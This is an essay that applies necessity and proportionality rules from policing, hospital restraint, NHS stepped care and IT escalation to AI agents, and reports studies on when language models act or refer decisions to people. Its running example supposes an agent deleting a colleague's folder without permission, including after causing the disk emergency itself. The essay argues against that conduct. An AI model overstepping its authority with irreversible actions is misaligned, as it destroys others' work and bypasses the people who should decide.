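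The strictest national wording on restraint and seclusion is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* on patients' rights, which hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare. Staff may use these measures only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, never for discipline, convenience or retaliation. Less restrictive interventions must first "have been determined to be ineffective", and staff must then choose the least restrictive measure that will work.

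| | Police force, under the Constitution | Restraint and seclusion, under the hospital regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A reasonable officer could have chosen this force | Nothing less restrictive would protect people |
| Permitted aims | Making a stop or arrest, or protecting someone | Immediate physical safety |
| Effect of a milder option that would have worked | Counts against the officer, but doesn't decide the matter | Rules the measure out |
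| Typical use | A court deciding afterwards whether an officer broke the law | Staff deciding what to do, and inspectors checking |

The last row explains much of the contrast. *Graham* is a test for lawsuits, and its counterpart in psychiatry, *Youngberg*, is just as deferential. Judges in both fields hesitate to award damages for a decision that a competent colleague might have made. An organisation that writes rules for its own staff has less reason to hesitate, because it can correct a poor decision without finding that anyone's constitutional rights were violated. Rules for an AI agent are closer to these staff rules, since the agent cannot be sued and the organisation that deploys it can require decisions that are better than barely defensible.

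### "Reasonable" and "necessary"

An action is reasonable if a competent person might choose it. It is necessary only if no milder available action would achieve the aim. A careful administrator might well move the old folder on the shared server to slower storage without asking anyone, so the move is probably reasonable. But it wasn't necessary if a message to the engineer would have led to the owner, who would gladly have deleted half the folder.

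Action *a* is necessary for aim *g* if *a* would achieve *g* and no milder available action would. Some actions can't be ranked against each other by severity, so more than one can meet this definition. If freezing a company's account and emailing a regulator would each stop a fraud, nothing milder would, and neither is milder than the other, then both count as necessary. The hospital regulation assumes that there is one least restrictive measure, which may not be true for a ward choosing between an injection and a locked room.

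The definition also treats success as certain. Suppose the engineer replies in time in 90% of cases, while deleting the folder always frees the space. Someone could argue that deletion is necessary because asking doesn't reliably work. The same argument could justify most severe actions, since their appeal is usually that they are more reliable.

This is one reason for a separate requirement of proportionality, which compares the harm an action does with the threat or the aim. In *Garner*, the officer had no other practicable way to stop the escape, so the shot was necessary for that aim, but it was disproportionate because stopping an unarmed burglar did not justify killing him. Tennessee's statute was flawed because it required necessity but not proportionality.

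Whether a severe step is necessary depends largely on how someone describes the aim. Shooting Garner was the only way to keep him from getting over the fence, but it defeated the aim of bringing him before a court, as the justices pointed out. An agent that takes its aim to be "remove this folder" will always find deletion necessary, because nothing else removes a folder. If it takes its aim to be a server with enough free space, it has several other options.

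### Police departments that require necessity

A growing number of police departments may be requiring force to be necessary as well as reasonable. Sutton and Dahir found that 48% of departments in the 100 largest US cities had some version of a "necessary" standard in the policies they collected through 2023. Cleveland has such a standard, and Oakland requires force to be reasonable, necessary and proportional. California changed its legal standard for deadly force from reasonableness to necessity in 2019.

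The figure comes from yes-or-no coding, so a policy that tells officers to use the "minimum level of force necessary" counts the same as one with a detailed test. It also leaves out smaller departments. A 2017 study of the 50 largest departments, which Sutton and Dahir summarise, had already found just under half advising officers to use only necessary force or to minimise the need for it. That category is looser, so it is hard to tell whether the true rise is substantial or quite small.

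A federal appeals court held in 1992 that a city can hold its officers to a higher standard than the Constitution does without increasing its liability. Sutton cites the decision in *Raising the Standard for Using Force* (2026) to answer the worry that stricter policies give people more to sue over. Arlington, Texas, separates department rules from the law in its written policy. The department disciplines an officer who breaks only its rule, and the courts deal with violations of the law.

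The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force*, part of a model policy that any department can adopt, has four threshold requirements:

1. Officers must use the available non-force options and give a verbal warning before using force.
2. They may use force only for a lawful objective, and only the minimum needed.
3. The force must be both necessary and proportionate.
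4. Anyone evaluating the force must consider all the circumstances.

The first three are conditions an officer can meet or fail, while the fourth is about how to judge the others. Some of them overlap, since force above the minimum is by definition unnecessary. The second requirement adds a closed list of seven lawful objectives, such as making an arrest or defending someone from attack. The Stanford Center deliberately left out preventing an escape and overcoming resistance, because without context those aims could justify too much. The omission is sensible but leaves a loophole, because an officer chasing a suspect can usually say that the aim was an arrest, which is on the list.

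The Stanford Center illustrates necessity with a 2020 traffic stop in Windsor, Virginia, where officers drew their guns on a compliant army lieutenant over a licence plate and later pepper-sprayed him. Its example of disproportionate force is a case where officers injured a 73-year-old woman with dementia while arresting her for an alleged minor theft. The second case doesn't clearly separate the two principles, since officers could surely have detained her more gently, which would make the force unnecessary as well.

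### Must the milder step come first?

The model policy and the hospital regulation differ on whether people have to try milder options first. The Stanford Center's policy bars officers from using force until they have "exhausted" all available non-force options. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, hospital staff only have to determine that less restrictive interventions would be ineffective. The medical record must list the alternatives they attempted "as applicable", which implies that sometimes there will be none. For example, a nurse whose patient is swinging a chair at someone doesn't have to try talking to the patient first if staff have determined that it would be ineffective.

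Requiring an attempt produces evidence, whereas a prediction that talking won't help comes from the person who wants to lock the door and is easy to write down afterwards. But an attempt can also do harm, or use up the time in which a moderate measure would still have worked. The word "available" in the model policy gives officers some room, because an option that takes ten minutes isn't really available to someone with ten seconds, so the two rules may be closer in practice than they look.

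Research offers little help in choosing between them. Shelfer (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics*, reviewed the evidence and found no published, peer-reviewed study of requiring officers to exhaust every alternative before using deadly force.

It seems best to require an agent to try a milder step first whenever failure would do little harm and leave the other options open, and otherwise to accept a reasoned prediction that the milder step would fail. Asking the engineer about the folder takes one message, but trying a milder response to an intruder who is copying the company's files could let the intruder finish copying them. The rule would also have to define an attempt, because agents work much faster than the people they wait for. An agent that sends three messages in thirty seconds to an engineer who is at lunch has not given the engineer a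 fair chance to reply.

### Do stricter rules reduce force?

*Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) examined 3,340 uses of force in three American police agencies whose policies restricted officers to different degrees. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than those under the more permissive ones, consistently across the analyses. Earlier research had mostly dealt with shootings, so this was useful evidence that policy might also affect the use of holds, sprays and batons.

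Shelfer describes the study as a comparison of one agency that had a restrictive, explicit force continuum with two that had looser ones. The study includes many incidents, but its sample for measuring the effect of policy is only three agencies, one of them strict. The strict agency may also have had closer supervision, different recruits or a chief who disliked force, and more incidents from the same three agencies could not separate those explanations from the effect of policy. A department that already used little force might also have found it easier to adopt a strict policy.

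Studies that follow one department through a change of rules avoid some of these problems. Shelfer reviews several on deadly force. Shootings fell after New York tightened its policy in 1972, and Kansas City and Dallas had similar results. Philadelphia's policy had opposite results under different leaders. Shootings rose after the city tightened its rule in 1973 under a mayor who openly favoured rough policing, and rose further after it dropped the rule a year later. When a reforming commissioner restored the rule after the mayor had left, shootings fell and stayed lower through the 1980s.

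Shelfer then compared 114 large agencies and found no evidence that those with more restrictive policies use less force. The restrictions came from a national reform campaign and included warnings and de-escalation, so the study did not directly test a necessity standard. The data were also too limited to detect small effects. Still, this is the broadest comparison here, and it makes a large effect from policy alone seem unlikely.

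Opponents of stricter rules, like critics of "minimal" force, worry that officers will hesitate. FLETC notes that using too little force doesn't violate the Constitution but may endanger the officer or others. Sutton replies that most departments have already adopted such restrictions, including bans on chokeholds, which rose from 22% to 92% in under a decade. This shows that the rules are politically feasible for departments, but not that officers are as safe as before.

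Officer injuries and deaths did not rise after New York's 1972 firearms policy, although some people at the time had expected them to. The justices in *Garner* rejected the objection that their rule demanded impossible split-second judgments, because police already make equally difficult ones and states with a similar rule had not found it hard to apply. Both cases concern firearms, where the old rules were very permissive. Nobody seems to have shown that a necessity standard for punches and sprays is equally safe for officers.

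The objection is weaker for most AI agents. An agent faces no physical danger, and on an ordinary task it can check a list of conditions without a noticeable delay. Hesitation still harms the user or a third party when a disk is about to fill or an attack is under way. The deploying organisation can decide in advance which quick, reversible steps the agent may take in those cases, which seems better than loosening the test for everything.

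### Four questions for an agent

The police and hospital requirements can be turned into four questions for an agent to answer before it takes a more severe step:

1. What aim does this step serve, and did someone with the authority to do so set that aim?
2. Which milder actions are available, and what shows that each of them would fail?
3. Is the harm to everyone affected in keeping with what is at stake?
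4. Does anything earlier in the task change these answers, including anything the agent did?

On the shared server, the engineer set the aim of freeing up space. That aim covers the disk but not obviously a colleague's work, so the first question gives the agent some reason to stop. The second question rules out deletion, because moving the folder would free the same space. It probably also rules out moving the folder, at least until the agent has asked the engineer and looked for temporary files that nobody will miss. A notice giving the folder's owner the date of the move would serve the same purpose as the warning in *Garner*.

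If there is no slower storage, nothing else on the disk is large enough to matter, and the engineer doesn't reply, deleting the folder is the only way to free the space. Deletion then passes the second question, as the shot at Garner did, but it fails the third, because the folder may be the only copy of a year's work and the problem is only a nearly full disk. The agent should report that it couldn't finish the task. The balance would be different if the full disk were about to bring down a hospital's patient records system, although by then a person ought to be making the decision.

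The outcome, good or bad, shouldn't affect the judgment of whether a severe step was justified. An agent that deletes a folder without checking it acts without justification, even if the folder turns out to be rubbish. Developers have good reason to learn from outcomes to improve later decisions, but if they count lucky deletions as good ones, they will be rewarding recklessness.

The answer to the second question also depends on which tools the agent gets from whoever sets it up. In Lake's case the search for alternatives failed because the services didn't exist, and an agent has the same problem if it can only keep or delete a folder. If it can also quarantine the folder for thirty days, it often won't need to delete it, however good or bad its judgment is.

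### When the agent caused the emergency

After *Barnes*, courts can no longer look only at an officer's last two seconds. Reviewers make the same mistake with an agent if they examine only the command that did the damage. For example, the agent might try to save space by compressing the colleague's folder, but write the compressed copy to the same disk. If the disk then fills up and a database on the server starts to fail, the agent might delete the original folder to rescue the database.

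The deletion looks less defensible in the context of the whole run, meaning everything the agent did from receiving the task to finishing it. On its own, it looks defensible because the database was failing, many people depended on it, and there was no time to ask. But the earlier steps show that the agent had filled the disk itself and could have taken the milder step of deleting the unfinished copy. That copy belonged to nobody else, and the agent knew about it because it had just made it.

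*Barnes* is not authority for holding the created emergency against the agent. The justices expressly declined to decide whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" affects the analysis, because the lower courts had never considered whether the officer should have stepped onto the doorsill. The officer argued that people don't lose the right to defend themselves by making a mistake. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a case note in a psychiatry and law journal, reports that four justices also wrote separately to stress how dangerous traffic stops are for police. Those justices may be reluctant to blame officers for danger that arises during a stop.

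The officer's argument has some force because his life was at stake. An agent has no life to defend, so its developers can be stricter than the courts have been. An agent that has caused an emergency may still need to act, since letting the database fail would add to the harm. But it should start by undoing its own steps, and its mistake shouldn't give it any new authority over other people's files. Training should be strict about this because, if graders score only the final step, a model that causes an emergency by mistake and then resolves it forcefully may score as well as one that never caused the emergency.

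## Stepping up on measured results

An agent that justifies a stronger step by saying milder ones would fail needs evidence for that claim. Police officers and ward staff mostly have to judge this from what they see. Mental health services have weeks rather than seconds to decide, and under stepped care they measure the patient's symptoms at every session.

### How stepped care works in England

England runs stepped care nationally through NHS Talking Therapies, a programme for anxiety and depression. Its low-intensity treatments are mostly guided self-help, in which a patient works through structured exercises and has short support sessions with a practitioner. High-intensity treatment is a full course of therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, with a more highly trained therapist.

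NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2024) tells services to offer the least intrusive treatment first, but only where there is evidence that it works for the patient's condition. People with post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression go straight to specialised therapy.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines, takes a similar approach in *Depression in adults* (2022). For less severe depression, clinicians should consider guided self-help first, though the patient can choose another recommended treatment or refuse them all. In *The matched care model* (2022), a one-page NICE summary, patients start at one of four levels based on severity. Someone with less severe depression who responds poorly to the first treatment moves to the level for more severe depression.

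Two questionnaires supply most of the results:

- The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures depression. It has nine questions about how often the patient has had a symptom in the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counts as a clinical case, and a change of 6 or more points counts as reliable.
- The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) measures anxiety with seven questions, for a total of 0 to 21. The cut-off is 8, and a reliable change is 4 or more points.

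A reliable change is larger than the ordinary variation in a person's answers. Services need both this test and the cut-off because either can mislead on its own. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 has crossed the cut-off but may only have had a slightly better fortnight. A patient whose score falls from 25 to 15 has improved a great deal but still scores above the cut-off.

The programme's strictest outcome, reliable recovery, combines the two. The patient must start at or above the cut-off on at least one scale and finish below the cut-off on both. At least one score must fall by a reliable amount, and neither may rise by a reliable amount.

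Measuring at every session also fixed a problem with missing data. Most services used to measure only at the start and end of treatment, so patients who left early often had no final score. Those patients tended to have done worse, so their missing scores made the services look better than they were. Now services nearly always have a recent score to use, and NHS England reports outcome data for 98.5% of patients who complete a course. It counts anyone without a final score as not recovered. Developers could similarly overestimate an agent's performance by scoring only the runs that finished.

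### One patient's scores

Suppose a patient with less severe depression starts guided self-help with weekly sessions. The scores are invented, but the rules are the real ones.

| Session | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 10 |

At session 3, her depression score has fallen by three points. This is encouraging but only half of a reliable change, and the score soon drifts back up. Neither score has changed reliably by session 4, which comes three weeks after the start, within the two to four weeks that NICE allows for a first review.

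The practitioner doesn't move the patient up to more intensive treatment yet. When a patient has not responded after four to six weeks of therapy, NICE advises clinicians to look first for an explanation, such as trouble at home, another illness or missed sessions. Here the practitioner asks at the first review and learns that the patient is working nights and skipping the exercises, so they move the calls to the afternoon and try again.

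By session 6 her scores have fallen by two points and one point, and both are still above the cut-offs. The practitioner takes the case to a supervisor, and they offer her high-intensity therapy. Under the manual, a patient who doesn't respond to low-intensity treatment and is still a clinical case should get at least one full course of high-intensity treatment. If she finishes that course with scores of 7 and 6, she has reliably recovered.

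The decision would be much harder if she had scored 10 and 7 at session 6. Her anxiety would have improved reliably, but she would still be a clinical case for depression by a single point. The manual's principles for stepping don't set a score that requires a move, so a supervisor could reasonably give self-help another fortnight before committing her to a long course of therapy.

An agent would probably be most likely to skip the search for an explanation in this procedure. If the engineer on the shared server hasn't answered a question about the old folder, the message may have gone to an address that nobody reads.

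### Does making patients fail first waste time?

Stepped care gives weeks of ineffective self-help to some patients who were always going to need full therapy. In stratified care, the main alternative, the service predicts at the start who will need intensive treatment and sends them straight to it.

Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, compared the two methods in a randomised trial with 951 patients at four services in northern England. They randomised the clinicians who carried out first assessments, 15 to each method, because a clinician who used both might have let one influence the other.

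Clinicians in the stratified group used a machine-learning program that estimated each patient's chance of full remission from symptom scores, daily functioning, personality traits, employment and ethnicity. The program recommended low-intensity treatment for "standard" cases and high-intensity treatment for "complex" ones, which had a poorer outlook. It also sent patients with certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, straight to therapy, as the guidelines require under either method. The clinician and patient then made the final choice together.

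The main outcome was a PHQ-9 score that ended below 10 after falling by at least 6 points. Among patients who started above the cut-off, 52.3% achieved this under stratified care and 45.1% under stepped care. Stratified care cost £104.50 more per patient, mainly because more people had the expensive high-intensity treatment. Under stratified care, 50.9% of patients started with low-intensity treatment, compared with 78.5% under stepped care.

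This supports the objection, though less than it first seems to. If stepped care's main fault is that it delays intensive treatment for patients who predictably won't recover without it, complex cases should have gained most from skipping the wait. Their recovery rate was 39.4% under stratified care and 33.8% under stepped care, but with only 225 such patients, that gap could easily be chance. The clear gain was among standard cases, 58.3% of whom recovered under stratified care and 48.3% under stepped care. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that stratified care may have done better just because more people got high-intensity therapy, rather than because the program picked the right people for it.

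Patients in the trial also rarely moved up. Of the 289 who started with low-intensity treatment under stepped care, only 28 went on to high-intensity treatment. Some of the others had recovered, and about three in ten patients in both groups dropped out. Still, one in ten is a small share for a system that depends on moving patients up when the first treatment doesn't work. Part of the loss may have come from leaving people on the first step, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of starting them there.

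Patients who move up to more intensive therapy usually change therapist and often have to wait again. Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid this handover in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*. Ten therapists trained at both levels treated 43 patients, moving between simple and intensive techniques as needed. Most patients still started with the simple ones. They finished 121 days sooner than similar patients who had gone through the two treatments in sequence, and needed about four fewer sessions. Their rate of reliable recovery was 54.1%, against 44.7% for the comparison patients, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that much of the lost time comes from the gap between the steps.

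### The case for starting low

In the trial, low-intensity self-help took up to eight half-hour sessions, and high-intensity therapy took up to twenty one-hour sessions. A full course of therapy can therefore use as much staff time as five courses of self-help. In a programme with more than a million referrals a year, giving everyone the stronger treatment first would mean much longer waits. Reviews cited by Delgadillo and colleagues found that stepped care works better than usual care. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* rates both stepped and stratified care as effective and cost-effective.

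A little algebra shows when starting low makes sense. Let *a* be the cost of the milder treatment, *b* the cost of the stronger one, *s* the chance that the milder one works, and *w* the harm of the delay if it doesn't. Starting low costs *a + (1 − s)(b + w)* on average, while starting high costs *b*. Starting low is therefore cheaper when

*s > (a + w) / (b + w)*

If self-help takes 4 hours of staff time, therapy takes 20 and delay does no harm, self-help is worth trying first if it works for more than 20% of patients. If a failed first step is as bad as losing another 10 hours, the threshold rises to 47%. This calculation assumes that everyone who needs the stronger treatment gets it, which was evidently not true in the trial.

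Stratified care applies the same test with a separate estimate of *s* for each patient. An agent could likewise make a separate estimate for each situation. Messaging the engineer takes almost no effort, and the delay is harmless while the disk still has room, so asking is worthwhile even if the engineer probably won't reply. If the disk will be full in two minutes, *w* is large and a slow, mild step may no longer be worth trying.

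### A referral threshold for agents

Stepped care relies on results that arrive after the first step. An agent about to delete a folder has to rely on a forecast instead, because by the time it sees the result, it may be too late to undo the deletion.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should refer a decision up to a person. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is right. If it acts, the expected cost is *(1 − p)* times the cost of an error. If it refers up, the cost is the reviewer's time. Referring up is cheaper when

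*p < 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)*

Suppose a review takes 5 dollars' worth of someone's time and an error costs 100 dollars. The threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should ask, because acting would cost 10 dollars on average and asking costs 5. At 97%, the agent should act, because the average cost of acting falls to 3 dollars.

The rule works only if the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten points will rate a decision with an 86% chance of being right at 96%, and act on it. This in effect lowers its threshold to 85%, so every decision between 85% and 95% goes ahead without review. If a thousand decisions are spread evenly over that range, about a hundred will be wrong, at a cost of $10,000, whereas reviewing all thousand would have cost $5,000. An agent that underestimates its accuracy by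 ten points makes no expensive mistakes, but it would refer everything for review, because it would rate even a certain answer at 90%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right, has time to look and costs a known amount. It also needs an accurate estimate of what an error would cost, including costs to people other than the user. If the folder on the shared server holds work that would cost 20,000 dollars to redo, the threshold for skipping a 5-dollar review is 99.975% confidence. No agent could plausibly be that sure about a stranger's folder, so it should ask. The exact threshold matters more for frequent decisions where errors cost little, such as which support tickets to close.

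The rule also covers only half of what a step up in therapy does. The agent can use it to decide whether to hand over a decision, but not to work out which action would be milder.

### How models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions for which there was a record of what people did or preferred. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the decision to a person.

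In the first set of tests, each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied the accuracy to find the level at which a model referred half of its decisions, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

The thresholds ran from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini, at 53%, tended to act on anything slightly better than a coin toss. Two models had thresholds above 100%, which means that, on the fitted trend, they would refer most decisions even with perfect accuracy. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger of two Qwen models was more cautious than the smaller (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano (91%). These models are old or small by now, so the spread matters more than any one figure. A company that swapped one model for another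 could change how often its agent asks for help without changing its written rules.

The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred decisions up. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). This measure is indirect because it assumes that a model uses its own estimate the same way it uses a stated percentage.

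An accurate average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment. An agent with these errors would waste reviewers' time on loans and let bad decisions about comments through.

The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds. They told models that an error was four times as bad as a referral, which makes the right threshold 75%, and let them reason longer before deciding. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice between acting and referring under that ratio.

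| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, neither change did much without the other. Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained the model on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a referral. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film ratings, which were not in the training examples.

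When the researchers took the hint away, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error carried four times the penalty of a referral, so that the exact figure mattered, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to apply the rule but not how accurate it was. This is a serious gap because a working agent isn't told the odds that a folder is abandoned.

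### Handing over partway through

An agent can ask for help before it has an answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through. A separate calculation keeps a running estimate of the small model's chance of success. It uses signs such as the model's uncertainty about each next word, and is based on how those signs related to success in earlier runs. When the estimate drops below a threshold, the stronger model takes over.

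If we ignore the computing time that an early handover saves, the threshold is *q − (cost of handover / cost of error)*, where *q* is the chance that the stronger model is right. The earlier rule used the same formula but assumed a perfect reviewer, so *q* was 1. If a handover still costs $5 and an error $100, a reviewer who is right 97% of the time lowers the threshold from 95% to 92%.

The small model alone solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks. Handing over 37% of the tasks raised this to about 75% with roughly the same amount of computing, because the small model abandoned doomed attempts early. Handing over only after the small model had finished took 1.41 times as much computing for the same accuracy. The test covered one pair of small models and one kind of task, so the saving may not carry over to other work.

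Given one task the small model would solve and one it would fail, the estimate ranked them correctly about 76% of the time by the end of a run, but did little better than chance at the beginning. The worst cases were those where the model was confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made up to 30% of failing runs look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often because nothing in those runs looked wrong.

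### A patient's score and an agent's confidence

The PHQ-9 and an agent's confidence are both self-reports, and both can be wrong. Delgadillo and colleagues warn that patients may give the answers they think are wanted. But patients report on their own symptoms, and the practitioner whose work is being assessed doesn't fill in the form. An agent's confidence is more like the practitioner's hunch that the treatment will work. Health services don't rely on that hunch alone, and there seems to be no good reason to trust an agent's confidence more.

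The scales also have a fixed meaning. A six-point change on the PHQ-9 counts as reliable in both Leeds and London, whereas an estimate of 90% from one model may be much less reliable than the same estimate from another model, or from the same model on a different task. An organisation deploying an agent would have to check the agent's estimates against the results of past decisions, separately for each kind of task, and repeat the check whenever the model changed.

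Agents could use outcome measures too. On the shared server, the operating system reports free space after every step, and the agent's opinion of its own work doesn't affect the number. The agent could clear temporary files, check the result, and consider something stronger only if the disk was still too full. This is close to stepped care, and it needs no forecast as long as the first steps are harmless.

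A good score can hide a bad result. NHS England describes a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder whose intrusive memories become less frequent. The patient may be recovering, or may be avoiding everything that brings the memories back, so the therapist also has to check the answers on avoidance. NHS England also warns services against discharging patients as soon as they cross the recovery threshold, because this improves the figures but leaves people less prepared to stay well. Similarly, the agent could free a lot of space on the server by deleting a colleague's folder. It therefore needs a second measure for the harm it might be doing, which in this case only the folder's owner can provide.

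## Passing a decision to someone with more authority or skill

When an agent doesn't know who owns a folder on a shared server, it has to pass the question of deleting it to someone who can identify the owner, because only the owner knows how much harm the deletion would do. Of the three fields, IT support has the most detailed rules for this, because help desks routinely hand cases to other people.

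### Support tiers

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, arranges support in tiers. IT Process Wiki's *Incident Management* describes a typical set:

- Self-service, where users solve simple problems with help pages and automated tools.
- First-level support, where help-desk staff try to fix the fault using a knowledge base or a standard procedure.
- Second-level support, from specialist teams.
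- Third-level support, from outside suppliers.

The Government of Ontario (2019) has a detailed standard of this kind for its own IT, which it rewrote after a series of outages in 2009. Every case enters through one service desk, and specialists don't start work until the desk has logged it. An incident manager at the desk stays accountable for the process no matter which team has the case. An agent needs a similar rule, because if it messages the engineer about the folder and then treats the matter as closed, nobody may be looking after the nearly full disk.

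### More skill or more authority

In ITIL, functional escalation moves a case to a team with more expertise, and hierarchical escalation brings in more senior managers. Definitions differ on how much those managers must do. The Government of Ontario counts "informing or involving" them as hierarchical escalation, so an email may be enough. Under EGI's *Escalation*, a definition used by a federation of European computing centres, responsibility for the case must pass temporarily to someone with more authority. Only EGI's version is referring up in the sense used here, because an agent that just copies a manager into a message still holds the decision.

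EGI also defines functional escalation more broadly, as a transfer to someone with different skills or privileges. This fits agents well, since an agent often knows how to do something but lacks permission.

The folder raises one question of skill and one of authority. The server's administrator is the right person to ask who owns it, because finding out takes skill, or at least access to the account records. The owner has the authority to decide whether it can be deleted, or perhaps the owner's manager does if the owner has left. An agent will naturally first ask the engineer who set the task, but the engineer may be unable to answer either question.

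### Priority, timers and the record

Help desks can't treat every case as urgent, so they set a priority from two judgments. Impact is how much of the organisation the fault affects, and urgency is how soon someone has to fix it. The Government of Ontario combines them in a grid, where 1 is the highest priority:

| Urgency | Extensive impact | Significant impact | Moderate impact | Minor impact |
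|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A failure that affects more than 1,000 users has extensive impact, and one that affects a single user has moderate impact. A case is critical if it involves a promise to restore the service within four and a half hours or an interruption to a VIP's service. A VIP's broken laptop, however, affects only one person and gets priority 3, the same as anyone else's. Eleven of the grid's sixteen boxes are priority 3, so the grid is good for picking out emergencies but of little help in ordering the rest.

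Each tier must also pass the case on if it hasn't fixed the fault within a set time. These limits have to add up to less than the promised restoration time. Severe cases move faster. Once an Ontario manager declares a major incident, outside suppliers go on standby immediately and tier 3 joins after two hours. Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* describes a separate timer for automatic escalation, in which software alerts the next person if nobody acknowledges the first alert in time. An agent waiting for a reply about the folder needs this timer, because the engineer may never have seen the message.

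Whoever passes on a case has to pass on its record too. Ontario's service desk writes down who reported the fault, which service it affects, the symptoms and the priority, and staff add what they try and the circumstances of each handover. For the folder, a useful referral would give its location, size and username, the date someone last opened it, the space the agent has already freed elsewhere, and the time left before the disk fills. It would also state exactly what the agent wants to do, because a yes to "Can I clean up the old data?" could mean almost anything.

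### One outage, level by level

At 8:32 on 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British airspace stopped working. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan included the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched this to Deauville in France, which has the same code, and calculated that the plane would leave British airspace before entering it. The system then shut down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

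NATS, the air traffic control company, had four levels of support. Level 1 engineers were always on site and each covered 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers each knew roughly five systems well, but were on call at home on public holidays. Level 3 engineers were design experts with no on-call rota, and Level 4 was the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft.

| Hours since failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:27 | Level 1 engineer tries restarting the software |
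| 0:34 | NATS first contacts the Level 2 engineer |
| 1:03–1:18 | NATS contacts two directors and the chief executive |
| 1:40 | Level 2 engineer agrees to come in |
| 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 3:15 | Level 2 engineer arrives |
| 3:21 | NATS contacts the Level 3 engineer |
| 4:00 | Stored flight data runs out |
| 4:07 | Call with the manufacturer |
| 4:54 | Test flight plans go through |
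| 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |

The chief executive heard about the failure two hours before the Level 3 engineer did. Hierarchical escalation worked quickly, but it brought in people who couldn't fix the software. The engineers followed the escalation protocol, which kept the case at Level 2 while the Level 2 engineer tried remote fixes and then travelled in.

Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting it. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after that call. If NATS had called the manufacturer and the Level 2 engineer at the same time, processing would have resumed at 2:22, assuming the same interval, just before the restrictions began. This is optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called. Still, calling earlier would have cost little, and the review put the likely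 total cost of the outage at £75 million to £100 million. The timers would have worked better if NATS had based them on the four hours of stored data, which set the real deadline.

An agent's escalation could fail in the same way as the backup. If a developer has an agent refer difficult questions to a second copy of the same model, the second copy can catch a random slip but will probably share the first copy's misunderstandings. Correcting those requires a decision-maker who knows something the first copy doesn't.

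### Bouncing, repetition and swarming

Teams can also reassign a case too many times. A specialist may decide that the fault belongs to another team and send the case back, and the next team may do the same. The Government of Ontario routes every reassignment through the service desk and measures how many cases teams reassign, which makes the problem visible but adds a step each time. Salesforce complains that customers have to repeat their problem to each new person. Anyone who has phoned a help desk will recognize this, though Salesforce has a reason to emphasize it because it sells software for an alternative.

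The alternative is swarming, in which the first person to take a case keeps it and brings in whoever can help, instead of passing it to the next level up. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Summary* quotes a former Cisco manager who calls this "playing catch, not ping pong".

Evidence that swarming works better is thin. *Benefits*, by the Consortium for Service Innovation, lists fewer transfers, quicker solutions to new problems and faster learning. It gives no figures and refers readers to case studies of organisations that adopted the method. The consortium developed swarming, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it warns that results vary with the share of new problems, how severe and complex they are, and how well staff already work together.

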